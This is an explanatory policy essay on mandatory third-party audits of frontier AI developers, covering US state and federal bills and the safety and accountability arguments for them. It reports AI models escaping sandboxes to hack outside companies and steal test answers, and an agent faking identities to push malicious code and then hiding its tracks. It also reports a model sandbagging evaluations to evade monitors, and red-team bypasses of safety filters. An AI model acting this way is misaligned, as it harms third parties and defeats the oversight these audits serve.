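# Arguments for Mandatory AI Auditing: Public Safety, Accountability to Firms' Own Commitments, and Regulatory Insight

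## What an AI audit is, and how mandatory audits reached the law

A third-party AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI developer's systems, records and claims by a qualified outside party, ending in a stated conclusion. In the United States, these audits have so far depended largely on the developer's consent. Since 2024, legislators in California, New York, Illinois and Congress have drafted bills to require outside scrutiny of the largest companies, and Illinois has enacted one that requires an annual audit. California and New York both dropped audit clauses from bills that later became law.

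The bills concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the current text of New York's law, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The heavier duties apply to developers whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The bills are meant to address catastrophic risk, which the New York and Illinois laws define as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. New York's list includes expert-level help with a biological weapon and a model's escape from its developer's control.

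### Audit, evaluation and verification

An AI audit can be compared to a financial audit. A company's managers draw up the annual accounts. An outside accounting firm then counts some of the stock in the warehouse, writes to the bank to confirm the balance, reads the contracts behind the largest sales, and signs an opinion on whether the accounts give a fair picture. Counting the stock is a measurement, and writing to the bank checks one claim. The audit is the whole exercise, and its purpose is to produce a signed opinion that a lender who has never seen the warehouse can rely on.

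*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal by 48 authors from research institutes, universities and testing firms, makes much the same distinctions for AI. Evaluation is any activity that measures what an AI system can do or tends to do. For example, an evaluator might ask a model several hundred virology questions and count the useful answers. Verification means confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a developer's report of how much computing power it used in training. An auditor may do both, and will also read governance records, interview staff and examine how the company protects its models from theft.

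The extra work matters because even a careful test of a model leaves out most of what the company does. It would not show whether a developer had run the model internally for months before releasing it to customers, or had guarded the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) so poorly that a thief could copy them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole organisation, with access to confidential material.

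AI audits differ from financial audits in two ways. First, AI auditors have no equivalent of the settled rules that accountants use to judge whether a set of accounts is fair, and Brundage and colleagues concede that audits need a meaningful set of standards to audit against. Second, a company's annual accounts cover a fixed period, but a developer may change a model or its surrounding software at any time, so an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

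Audits also differ in thoroughness. The same paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to mark how much confidence an audit supports. An AAL-1 audit, which the paper describes as the peak of current practice, is limited and time-bounded, and the auditor takes much of the company's information on trust. An auditor at AAL-4 could rule out material deception by the company. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and it describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible. A statute that requires only "an annual audit" therefore doesn't specify how much assurance the audit must provide.

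### Compliance audits and adequacy assessments

Large developers publish frontier AI frameworks, which set out how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. An outside examiner can use such a framework in two different ways.

In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the firm did what its framework or the law requires. Suppose a firm promises in its framework to run a biological-weapons test before every release. The auditor compares the test records with the release dates and reports that the firm skipped the test for one model.

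In an adequacy assessment, the assessor judges whether the safeguards are good enough, whatever the firm promised. If the same firm had run the test every time, the assessor could still find the questions so easy that the test would have missed a dangerous model.

A firm that keeps every promise in a weak safety framework can pass an audit of compliance and fail one of adequacy. The reverse can also happen, when a firm breaks an ambitious framework but remains safer than its competitors. Compliance is easier to audit because the standard is already written down, but the firm chose that standard when it wrote the framework. Auditing adequacy requires someone other than the firm to decide how much safety is enough.

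Statutes can blur the line between checking compliance and judging adequacy. If a law forbids releasing a model that poses an "unreasonable" risk, an auditor checking compliance has to decide what is reasonable, which means judging adequacy. The auditor can rely on records alone when the law requires only that a developer follow its own document. The California and New York bills moved from the broader kind of duty towards this narrower one.

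### Three reasons, often for the same bill

The public-safety argument for mandatory audits is that an outside examiner can catch a dangerous capability or a weak safeguard before it causes serious harm. The accountability argument is that developers have made public promises about safety, and outsiders need a way to check whether developers keep them. The regulatory-insight argument is that audits would give governments and researchers knowledge that otherwise stays inside the companies.

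Advocates often defend one bill on all three grounds, sometimes within a few lines. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other organisations wrote to the leaders of the US Senate. The signatories made the safety argument by pointing to recent incidents of AI models escaping human oversight. They also complained that neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight" into what the models can do, and that nobody can tell whether companies are following "even their own commitments." They concluded that "auditing of AI models must be both mandatory and conducted independently."

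That is effective advocacy, but it hides a disagreement about the auditor's purpose. The signatories also wrote that AI companies cannot be trusted to set the rules that protect public safety. On that view, an audit against a firm's own framework would be inadequate because the firm wrote the rules. Someone who cares mainly about whether firms keep their promises could be satisfied with such an audit.

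Brundage and colleagues also make a commercial argument, and they give it as much space as safety. They argue that customers, investors and insurers will put money into AI more readily if someone independent has checked the developers' claims. This is a reason for firms to buy audits, but it does not by itself show that a government should require them. The paper's eight headline recommendations rely on accreditation, insurance, public procurement and research funding, and none is a general legal duty on developers to undergo an audit. Brundage and colleagues also argue that participation has to be wide, because a careful developer that pays for audits may otherwise fall behind a rival that does not. Much of the dispute over mandates is about whether wide participation requires a law.

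### The legislative record

| Measure | Key date | Outside examination | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | 2024 | Annual third-party audit | Governor vetoed it, September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | July 2025 (committee amendments) | Annual audit against the firm's own protocol, from 2030 | Became law without the audit |
| New York RAISE Act, first version | Passed June 2025 | Third-party audit of compliance with the act | Governor signed it in December 2025 on condition of changes |
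| New York RAISE Act, amended | Signed March 27, 2026 | No audit; firms disclose their use of outside evaluators | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 6, 2026 | Annual independent audit, from 2028 | Law |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026 | Outside review of frontier developers | Not enacted |
| Federal AI Risk Management and Security Act | September 29, 2026 | Government board sees models 45 days before release | One senator's objection blocked it |

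California's SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, was the most demanding of the state bills. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarized it in *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill that followed. SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a model, keep the ability to shut it down, assess its risks, and put reasonable safeguards in place before release, subject to third-party auditing. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a state Board of Frontier Models. An auditor working under those terms would almost certainly have had to consider whether a developer's precautions were adequate.

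Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In the passage the committee quoted, he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities." His objection was to the evidence for the whole scheme and did not single out auditors. Newsom then convened a working group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended third-party assessments, among other measures.

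Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was much less demanding. It required large developers to publish a safety protocol but did not set standards for it, and it had passed the state Senate 37 to 0. As of early July 2025, the bill did not require an audit. If a developer hired a third party to do an assessment, it had to publish the results, how much access the third party had before release, whether the third party was independent, and any limits the developer had placed on its work or on what it could disclose.

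On July 16 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed to go further. Its amendments would have required an annual third-party audit of whether each developer complied with its own safety protocol, a compliance audit in the strict sense. The committee delayed the requirement until 2030 so that a "nascent industry" of AI auditors could grow to meet the demand. It was in effect accepting that several generations of models would appear in the four and a half years before the first compulsory audit. Legislators removed the requirement before passage, and SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 without it.

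New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed a similar course. The legislature passed it in June 2025. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* reported that the bill sent to the governor would have required large developers to commission third-party audits of their compliance with the act. It would also have barred them from deploying models that could create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a compliance audit would again have partly assessed whether their safety measures were adequate. The bill set penalties of up to $30 million.

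Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, after agreeing changes with the legislature. The law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that her signing memorandum criticised the bill for imposing broad obligations "without adequate specificity," and that the amendments met her concerns by aligning the act with California's law. By then, California's law had no audit requirement. The amendments may have removed New York's audit requirement only as part of replacing the old text, since the objection that DWT quotes does not single out audits. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* dates the final signature to March 27, 2026.

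Published accounts disagree about whether any audit remains. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, a legal alert from March 2026, still lists audits among the obligations that the act imposes. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version omits them. The statute bears MultiState out. The amending bill repeals the whole of the earlier article and substitutes a new one, and the new sections on transparency, reporting, violations and disclosure statements contain no duty to hire an auditor. (The JD Supra alert also gives the effective date as July 1, 2027, six months later than the date in DWT's and Wiley's accounts, which is another reason to distrust it on this point.)

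The text that the New York State Senate published retains only two requirements concerning outside scrutiny. A large developer's framework must describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. The developer's report on each new model must also summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved." On a plain reading, a developer could meet this second requirement by reporting that it involved none.

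The omission is notable because the amended act relies so heavily on the framework. A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes and may not make materially misleading statements about that compliance. If it breaks either rule, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York has therefore made a company's own promises legally binding without appointing anyone to check them routinely. The state will have to learn of a breach from a whistleblower, a report of a critical safety incident (such as a loss of control that injures someone), or the summaries of risk from internal use that developers must send to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, by default every three months. DWT notes that the department also has broad power to make rules, so the practical demands on developers may grow.

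**Illinois and Congress.** Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo an annual independent audit from 2028. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from the same month, would put outside review of frontier developers into federal law.

The most visible attempt in Congress came on September 29, 2026, when Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a safety bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, by unanimous consent. Under this procedure, a single objection is enough to stop a bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected.

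This bill, which people often mention alongside mandatory audits, would have used a different mechanism. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that it would have created an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have had to put safety plans in place, give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, and report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours where national security was in imminent danger. In that account, the government does the examining, and no private auditor appears. The design is closer to an adequacy assessment than to a compliance audit, since the board, not the developer, would have written the standards.

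Cruz objected to this feature. He told the Senate that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority and that he would rather see a role for "independent judges." Roll Call does not report whether he meant courts or outside experts. If he meant experts, he might accept private auditors. Cruz also wanted any federal law to deal with what he called a patchwork of state laws. If that means overriding state laws, it threatens the Illinois audit. Other Republicans were less opposed to outside checks. Thom Tillis of North Carolina suggested certification, possibly like the international standards for quality management, and Josh Hawley of Missouri called the same day for compulsory national-security testing before release.

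Meanwhile, President Trump hosted AI executives at the White House, where they signed voluntary commitments. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a co-sponsor of Warner's bill, asked on the Senate floor whether companies preparing for the largest stock-market listings in history would really regulate themselves if doing so lowered their valuations.

Cruz said he was still working on a separate catastrophic-risk bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Everett and Gold (2026) reported that morning in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. Warner said on October 1 that he would keep pushing his own bill, though he expected Congress to stay away until after the election.

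## The public-safety case: audits to prevent serious harm

Members of Congress who want outside review of AI developers mostly defend it as protection against disaster. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23, 2026, is the fullest federal bill of this kind. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes a co-sponsor, Erin Houchin of Indiana, who pointed out that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week. Such statements rest on a longer argument, and some of its steps are much better supported than others.

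### From harm to a legal duty

The argument begins with harm to people who have no dealings with the AI developer. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, for example, the patients suffer. The developer may pay compensation and lose customers, but it cannot pay out more than it owns, so the victims of a large enough disaster would bear most of the loss themselves.

The companies that decide how much risk to take with a new model also gain from releasing it quickly, since it earns nothing until it is on sale. They write the safety tests, decide what counts as passing and choose what to tell the public. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, contrast this with aviation, where Boeing does not decide alone whether a new aircraft is ready to fly. Hiring outside testers only partly removes the conflict of interest. Developers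 usually show confidential material to outsiders under private contracts, and Brundage and colleagues report that they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Even an honest manager has a strong incentive to interpret an ambiguous test result favorably when the launch is three weeks away.

Even a developer with no such incentive would have blind spots. Engineers tend to test a safeguard against the attacks they had in mind when they built it. An outsider with different training will try other things and may find a fault while the developer can still fix it. Expecting an audit may also change behaviour beforehand. Staff who know that an examiner will read their test records, for example, have a reason to keep better ones.

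The case for requiring audits by law, rather than leaving developers to buy them voluntarily, rests on competition. Suppose one developer submits to a thorough audit, which finds a flaw that takes two months to fix. Meanwhile, a rival that skipped the audit releases its own model and takes the customers. The public is hardly safer, because the rival's model may have the same flaw, and the careful developer has learned to choose a shallower audit next time. A rule that binds both companies removes the careful developer's disadvantage.

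The argument depends mainly on two of these premises. The first is that outside examiners find serious faults that the developer would otherwise have missed or left alone, since audits that don't do this add expense without improving safety. The second is that competition keeps developers from voluntarily accepting enough scrutiny; a mandate would be unnecessary if they already did.

The evidence on competition is mixed. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reported in May that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give the government access to unreleased models, as Anthropic and OpenAI already did. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, does the testing and had by then completed more than 40 assessments. Five rivals accepted outside testing without a law requiring it, which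 counts against the simplest version of the race argument. But Sexton's *Check Before Launch* (2026) points out that a developer can leave a voluntary arrangement at any time. The race argument is therefore most persuasive for findings that would delay a developer by weeks, because those would tempt it to leave.

### What government testers found

The evidence that audits find faults is stronger. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of what CAISI and its counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), had found in their products.

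CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found two new security flaws but at first thought other protections made them useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with an "agent hijacking" attack, in which an attacker gets the agent to follow hostile instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. CAISI had seen the product early, but it did this testing on the released version, which customers were already using.

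This is good evidence for the blind-spot premise, because the attack required skills in both conventional software security and machine learning, and a specialist in only one could easily have missed it.

AISI examined a different danger, that someone might use ChatGPT Agent or GPT-5 to help make a biological weapon. From May to August 2025, its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that defeat a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. OpenAI gave them prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the internal models that monitor conversations. The testers repeatedly found weaknesses, waited for OpenAI to strengthen the system, and tried again, filing more than a dozen detailed reports. By the end, AISI judged that developing a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off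 so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the jailbreak was ready.

Both institutes also tested the filters that Anthropic uses to block dangerous conversations. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that testers got past an early filter simply by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the request, a flaw Anthropic then patched. A more serious attack encoded harmful exchanges so that the filters did not recognise them, and Anthropic responded by restructuring the whole system instead of blocking only that attack.

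These cases are not exceptional. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that its testers found vulnerabilities in every system they examined. It also records progress. Of two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as much expert effort to break as the other for some kinds of request. The figure does not show how much of the improvement came from outside testing.

These examples show that outside experts find real faults and that developers often fix them quickly, but they are weaker evidence that the testing prevented serious harm. Both companies chose what to publish, and neither listed the findings it left unfixed. The AISI team worked with inside information and with OpenAI's account bans switched off, so ordinary criminals might never have found some of the flaws it found. OpenAI's own staff might have found others, since the company reports more than 5,000 hours of further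 testing of its biological safeguards, some of it internal.

AISI and OpenAI met roughly once a week for months, and OpenAI concluded that ongoing work of this kind can yield more than a single pre-release evaluation does. For anyone drafting an auditing law, this is a reason to prefer sustained access to a yearly visit.

A case from September 2026 bears more directly on self-assessment. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on the day of release, described the model as better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra had drawn about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Twenty-five days later, AISI reported that, in its own simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity more often than earlier OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack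 plants malicious code in software that other people rely on.) Both results can be correct because the tests measured different behaviour, but a customer who had read only OpenAI's summary would have missed an important exception.

### The incidents of July 2026

Advocates of mandatory audits rely more on a series of accidents than on these tests. According to Freedman and Hadfield, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that some of its models, including one still in testing, had escaped a sandbox, a sealed environment where developers run risky tests. The models exploited an unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test they were taking.

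Freedman and Hadfield report that Anthropic then reviewed its own records and found an older failure that nobody had noticed at the time. A contractor had mistakenly given a test environment internet access, and Anthropic's models had used it to hack three outside companies. The models took data in one of these break-ins and left malware in another.

Freedman and Hadfield, who support the FRONTIER Act, conclude that the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to disclose them, and that no independent institution would have discovered them. That goes too far for the OpenAI case, since by their own account Hugging Face's security team had noticed suspicious activity. The Anthropic case fits their argument much better, because the evidence was in the company's files for months. An auditor who sampled the test records or checked how the contractor had set up the environment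 might have found the problem sooner.

Two further cases complicate the argument, because the accidents happened during tests run by outside testers. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which AI agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

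In the worst sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported a similar episode at Irregular, a firm that tests models for OpenAI. There, models that had internet access by mistake broke into a real website that happened to share its name with the exercise's fictional company.

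Outside examination therefore carries risks, and a law that required many more such tests would create many more chances for an accident. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' protective filters, as evaluators commonly do to measure what a model can achieve. It acknowledged that it had not revisited that choice quickly enough as the models improved. The agents' actions began on July 25, but AISI's security team did not notice until July 28, when it saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

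The same episode also shows what outside testing can reveal. AISI said it had never seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. OpenAI learned from AISI on August 3 that its own model was involved.

Developers do act after an accident. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company imposed strict controls on training and testing after the Hugging Face break-in. As Astra's hacking ability became clearer, OpenAI added encryption for the model's files, monitoring that alerts staff who can stop a task, and an alignment evaluation that can block internal use. No law required these measures. The public-safety argument is that an outside examiner should prompt such changes before a break-in occurs.

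### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), turns that argument into duties that grow with a company's size. It measures size by the revenue and AI spending of the company and its affiliates over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Threshold | Outside examination |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | None required, but the developer must publish a report on each new model and notify the government of critical safety incidents |
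| Large frontier developer | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Annual compliance audit against the developer's own framework |
| Very large frontier developer | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | The compliance audit, plus continuing assessment by an independent verification organization |

An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private body that the government licenses to perform adequacy assessments, which judge whether a developer manages catastrophic risk well enough. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the bill, traces the idea to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark.

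In the proposed process, a very large developer hires and pays an IVO and must give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the developer and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time, so the developer has no formal chance to soften it. The developer then has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about any faults. Within seven more days, the IVO must give a signed opinion on whether that is enough, and the developer must pass the opinion on to the Under Secretary. If new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, the IVO must report it within seven days. These duties also cover models that a developer uses only internally.

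The IVO's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation," which the bill defines as mitigation sufficient to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. Suppose two models are equally likely to help someone build a weapon, but one also speeds up the search for new medicines. An IVO could pass that model and fail the other, although both pose the same danger to bystanders. The public-safety argument started from the complaint that strangers bear the risks while developers and customers collect the gains, yet this definition lets those gains offset the risks. An IVO would also have to estimate both benefits and risks for a model that few people have used, and it is unclear whether anyone has the methods to do this.

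The strongest power is for emergencies. If an IVO decides that a model's shortcomings pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, and may also act without a referral. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts at most 45 days. A final order needs written findings and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary must make a fresh finding to renew it. A company that breaks an order could face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who breaks one wilfully could face up to ten years in prison.

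If an IVO finds a developer's safeguards inadequate but no imminent catastrophe justifies an emergency order, the developer can reject the IVO's recommendations without being fined under the IVO section. The fines in that section, up to $1 million a day, apply to a developer that fails to hire an IVO, give it access, respond to it or publish a redacted report. The bill leaves the question of when a developer must take corrective action to later regulations. Until then, a negative opinion would put pressure on the developer mainly through embarrassment and the threat of a referral.

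The IVO has its own reason to be strict, because it can lose its licence if a model it verified is found to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the fault and the developer ignored its advice. But the bill shields it from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except where its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

The thresholds could also let some companies escape the rule, which matters if it has to bind every competitor. King observes that a research company could spend well over $10 billion before earning any revenue and still not count as very large. Under the bill's wording, such a company would also avoid the compliance audit, because that tier has a minimum revenue too. King also objects that the Under Secretary may raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so a developer that learned to build an equally capable model with less computing power could fall outside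 the law.

Even if the bill passed promptly, the duty to hire an IVO would begin no earlier than a year after the government licenses the first one able to take on work. The bill also bars states from imposing their own third-party auditing duties on developers, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the Illinois law, the only audit mandate already enacted, among the targets of that clause. Safety advocates would therefore be giving up an existing law for a stronger federal mandate that does not yet exist.

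### Barring release until a model passes

The FRONTIER Act lets a developer release a model without anyone's permission. Sexton, writing for the think tank Third Way, regards this as the Act's critical omission. Sexton would require a review before release and keep any model that failed it off the market. Either CAISI or licensed IVOs could run the review. Any decision to block a model would be temporary and reversible as far as possible, and trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get new models first.

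Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had proposed a government version a year earlier. According to Reason (2025), their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make developers submit information about their models to the Energy Department for testing and approval before deployment. Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) also reported that developers would have to take part before a model could enter interstate or foreign commerce.

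The main attraction of such a gate is that it moves the burden of proof from the government to the developer. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government has to show that a model poses an imminent catastrophe before it can stop a release. With a gate, the developer has to satisfy a reviewer first, and an unfinished review counts against release. This matters most for irreversible harms, such as those from publishing a model's weights, which the developer can't recall once people have copied them.

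A requirement to evaluate models before release can be weaker than it looks, however. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan under which CAISI would have to evaluate every frontier model before release but could not block one, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. The institute objects that the strength of such a requirement is limited by the agency's capacity to keep up. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and calls for at least $100 million a year.

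Giving the government power to block unsafe releases raises the opposite worry, that it could misuse that power. On June 12, 2026, by Sexton's account, the US government issued an export-control directive that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model worldwide. Another company had found a way around the model's guardrails and alerted officials who had played no part in earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. Sexton argues that officials already hold an unpredictable veto and that a statutory process would constrain it. But a critic could conclude that a government willing to act this way should not get a formal veto over every release. Sexton concedes that a future administration could use the power for reasons other than safety.

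Secrecy about how the government reviews models before release adds to the problem. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* describes a letter, led by two advocacy groups, that pressed the government to disclose its review process. A nonprofit has also sued to obtain the framework. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by making its emergency orders the only way federal officials can restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

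A gate also would not have stopped the accidents that gave these bills their urgency. At least one of the models in the Hugging Face break-in was still in testing, so a review just before release would have come too late. AISI's accident happened during the kind of test that a gate would require. Gates protect people from what customers might do with a finished model, but the July accidents happened before that stage. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* quotes Daniel Ho of Stanford University making a related point about the Hawley–Blumenthal bill: "pre-deployment testing is important, but it is not enough." Ho wanted lawmakers to pair testing with reports of harm after release.

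### When an audit is worth its cost

A short calculation shows what the safety case depends on. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The yearly benefit of an audit to society is

benefit = p × d × f × L

where p is the chance in a given year that a fixable flaw causes a severe incident, d is the share of such flaws that the audit detects, f is the share of detected flaws that the developer then fixes, and L is the loss if the incident happens. To avoid giving the audit too much credit, d should include only flaws that the developer would not have found and fixed on its own.

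Suppose that p is 0.5%, d is 0.3 and f is 0.8. Their product is 0.0012, so the audit prevents, on average, 0.12% of the loss each year. That is a benefit of $1.2 million if the loss is $1 billion, and $12 million if it is $10 billion. An audit that costs $5 million is therefore worth its cost at the larger loss but not the smaller one, and it breaks even at a loss of about $4.2 billion. Under the bills, a risk counts as catastrophic at roughly $1 billion in property damage, so on these numbers the case for an audit depends on losses several times larger than the legal threshold.

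The result depends heavily on guesses. If p is really 0.25%, the break-even loss doubles to about $8.3 billion, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate p. The formula also leaves out some benefits, most importantly any improvements developers make because they expect an audit. It omits the downsides of staff time, delays to harmless products, and the risk of an accident during the audit.

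The same arithmetic explains why a developer might refuse an audit that society should want. Suppose the loss would be $10 billion, but the developer expects to bear only a tenth of it, because it could not pay more or because victims could not prove their claims. The audit is then worth $12 million to society as a whole but only $1.2 million to the developer, which would lose money by spending $5 million on it. This is true even if developers are not racing each other, so the case for a mandate does not depend entirely on the competition premise.

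Cost is a smaller concern for the developers that spend the most. A developer that just meets the FRONTIER Act's highest spending threshold spends about $3.3 billion a year on AI, and a $5 million audit would be about 0.15% of that. For a small developer whose models could do only modest damage, the same audit would take up a far larger share of the budget and prevent far less harm. This supports a narrow mandate that covers the few companies whose failures could do enormous harm.

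### Dangers that nobody has thought of

One objection is that auditors can test only for dangers that someone has already imagined, while the worst disasters may come from dangers no one has imagined. AISI's accident seems to support this. No checklist would have included an agent inventing people to bully a volunteer programmer, and even AISI, which employs specialists in dangerous AI behaviour, wrote that the agents' conduct was "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate."

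But the agent reached that programmer through ordinary weaknesses. The agents had open internet access, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without exceeding its intended limits, though agents also misbehaved when the instructions were sound. An auditor could have criticised each of these arrangements, as well as the contractor's accidental internet connection in Anthropic's case, without predicting what a model would do. AISI has since begun building tighter network controls and live monitoring, which should help contain many kinds of misbehaviour, including kinds that nobody has seen.

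The objection is harder to answer when a model conceals what it can do. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, according to OpenAI's safety overview. OpenAI stressed that these findings came largely from tests with such instructions. Still, an auditor who relied on the same tests and monitors could pass a model that was hiding a dangerous ability, and d in the formula above would be close to zero for that danger. OpenAI concluded that the field needs auditing techniques that go beyond reading a model's written reasoning. Until those exist, an auditor can do more by checking whether the developer could contain a model with hidden abilities than by trying to certify that the model has none.

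## The accountability case: holding firms to their own commitments

The accountability argument rests on auditors being able to establish whether a developer kept its public promises, which may be possible even when they cannot certify that its model is safe. Because of such promises, a legislator may decide that a stricter law is unnecessary, a hospital may buy the product, or an engineer may join the company. Hardly any of these people can see the test records they would need to check the promises themselves.

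The argument's main attraction is that the state only has to check whether a firm did what it said it would do, not decide what is safe. Legislators who know little about machine learning can pass such a law, and a firm can hardly call a standard unworkable when it wrote it. The argument also holds if AI turns out to be less dangerous than many people fear, because a developer that falsely says it tested a model has misled its customers even if the model never hurts anyone.

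Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety policies, considers California's SB 53 a very low bar. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), he says companies must "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan" of their choice, communicate honestly about it and not violate it. Illinois kept these requirements and also requires an auditor.

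### Illinois SB 315, clause by clause

SB 315 passed the Illinois Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The enacted law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same audit and penalty clauses as the *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed on May 19. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later.

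From January 1, 2028, a large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten matters. These include the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that apply at those thresholds, the protection of unreleased model weights, and the risks from models the developer uses only internally. The word "approaches" leaves most of the substance to the developer. The developer must describe its thresholds, but the Act sets no maximum level of risk and specifies no test that every model must pass.

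The developer must review the framework at least once a year. It may rewrite the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification for any material change within 30 days. An auditor will therefore need to know which version applied on the day of each decision.

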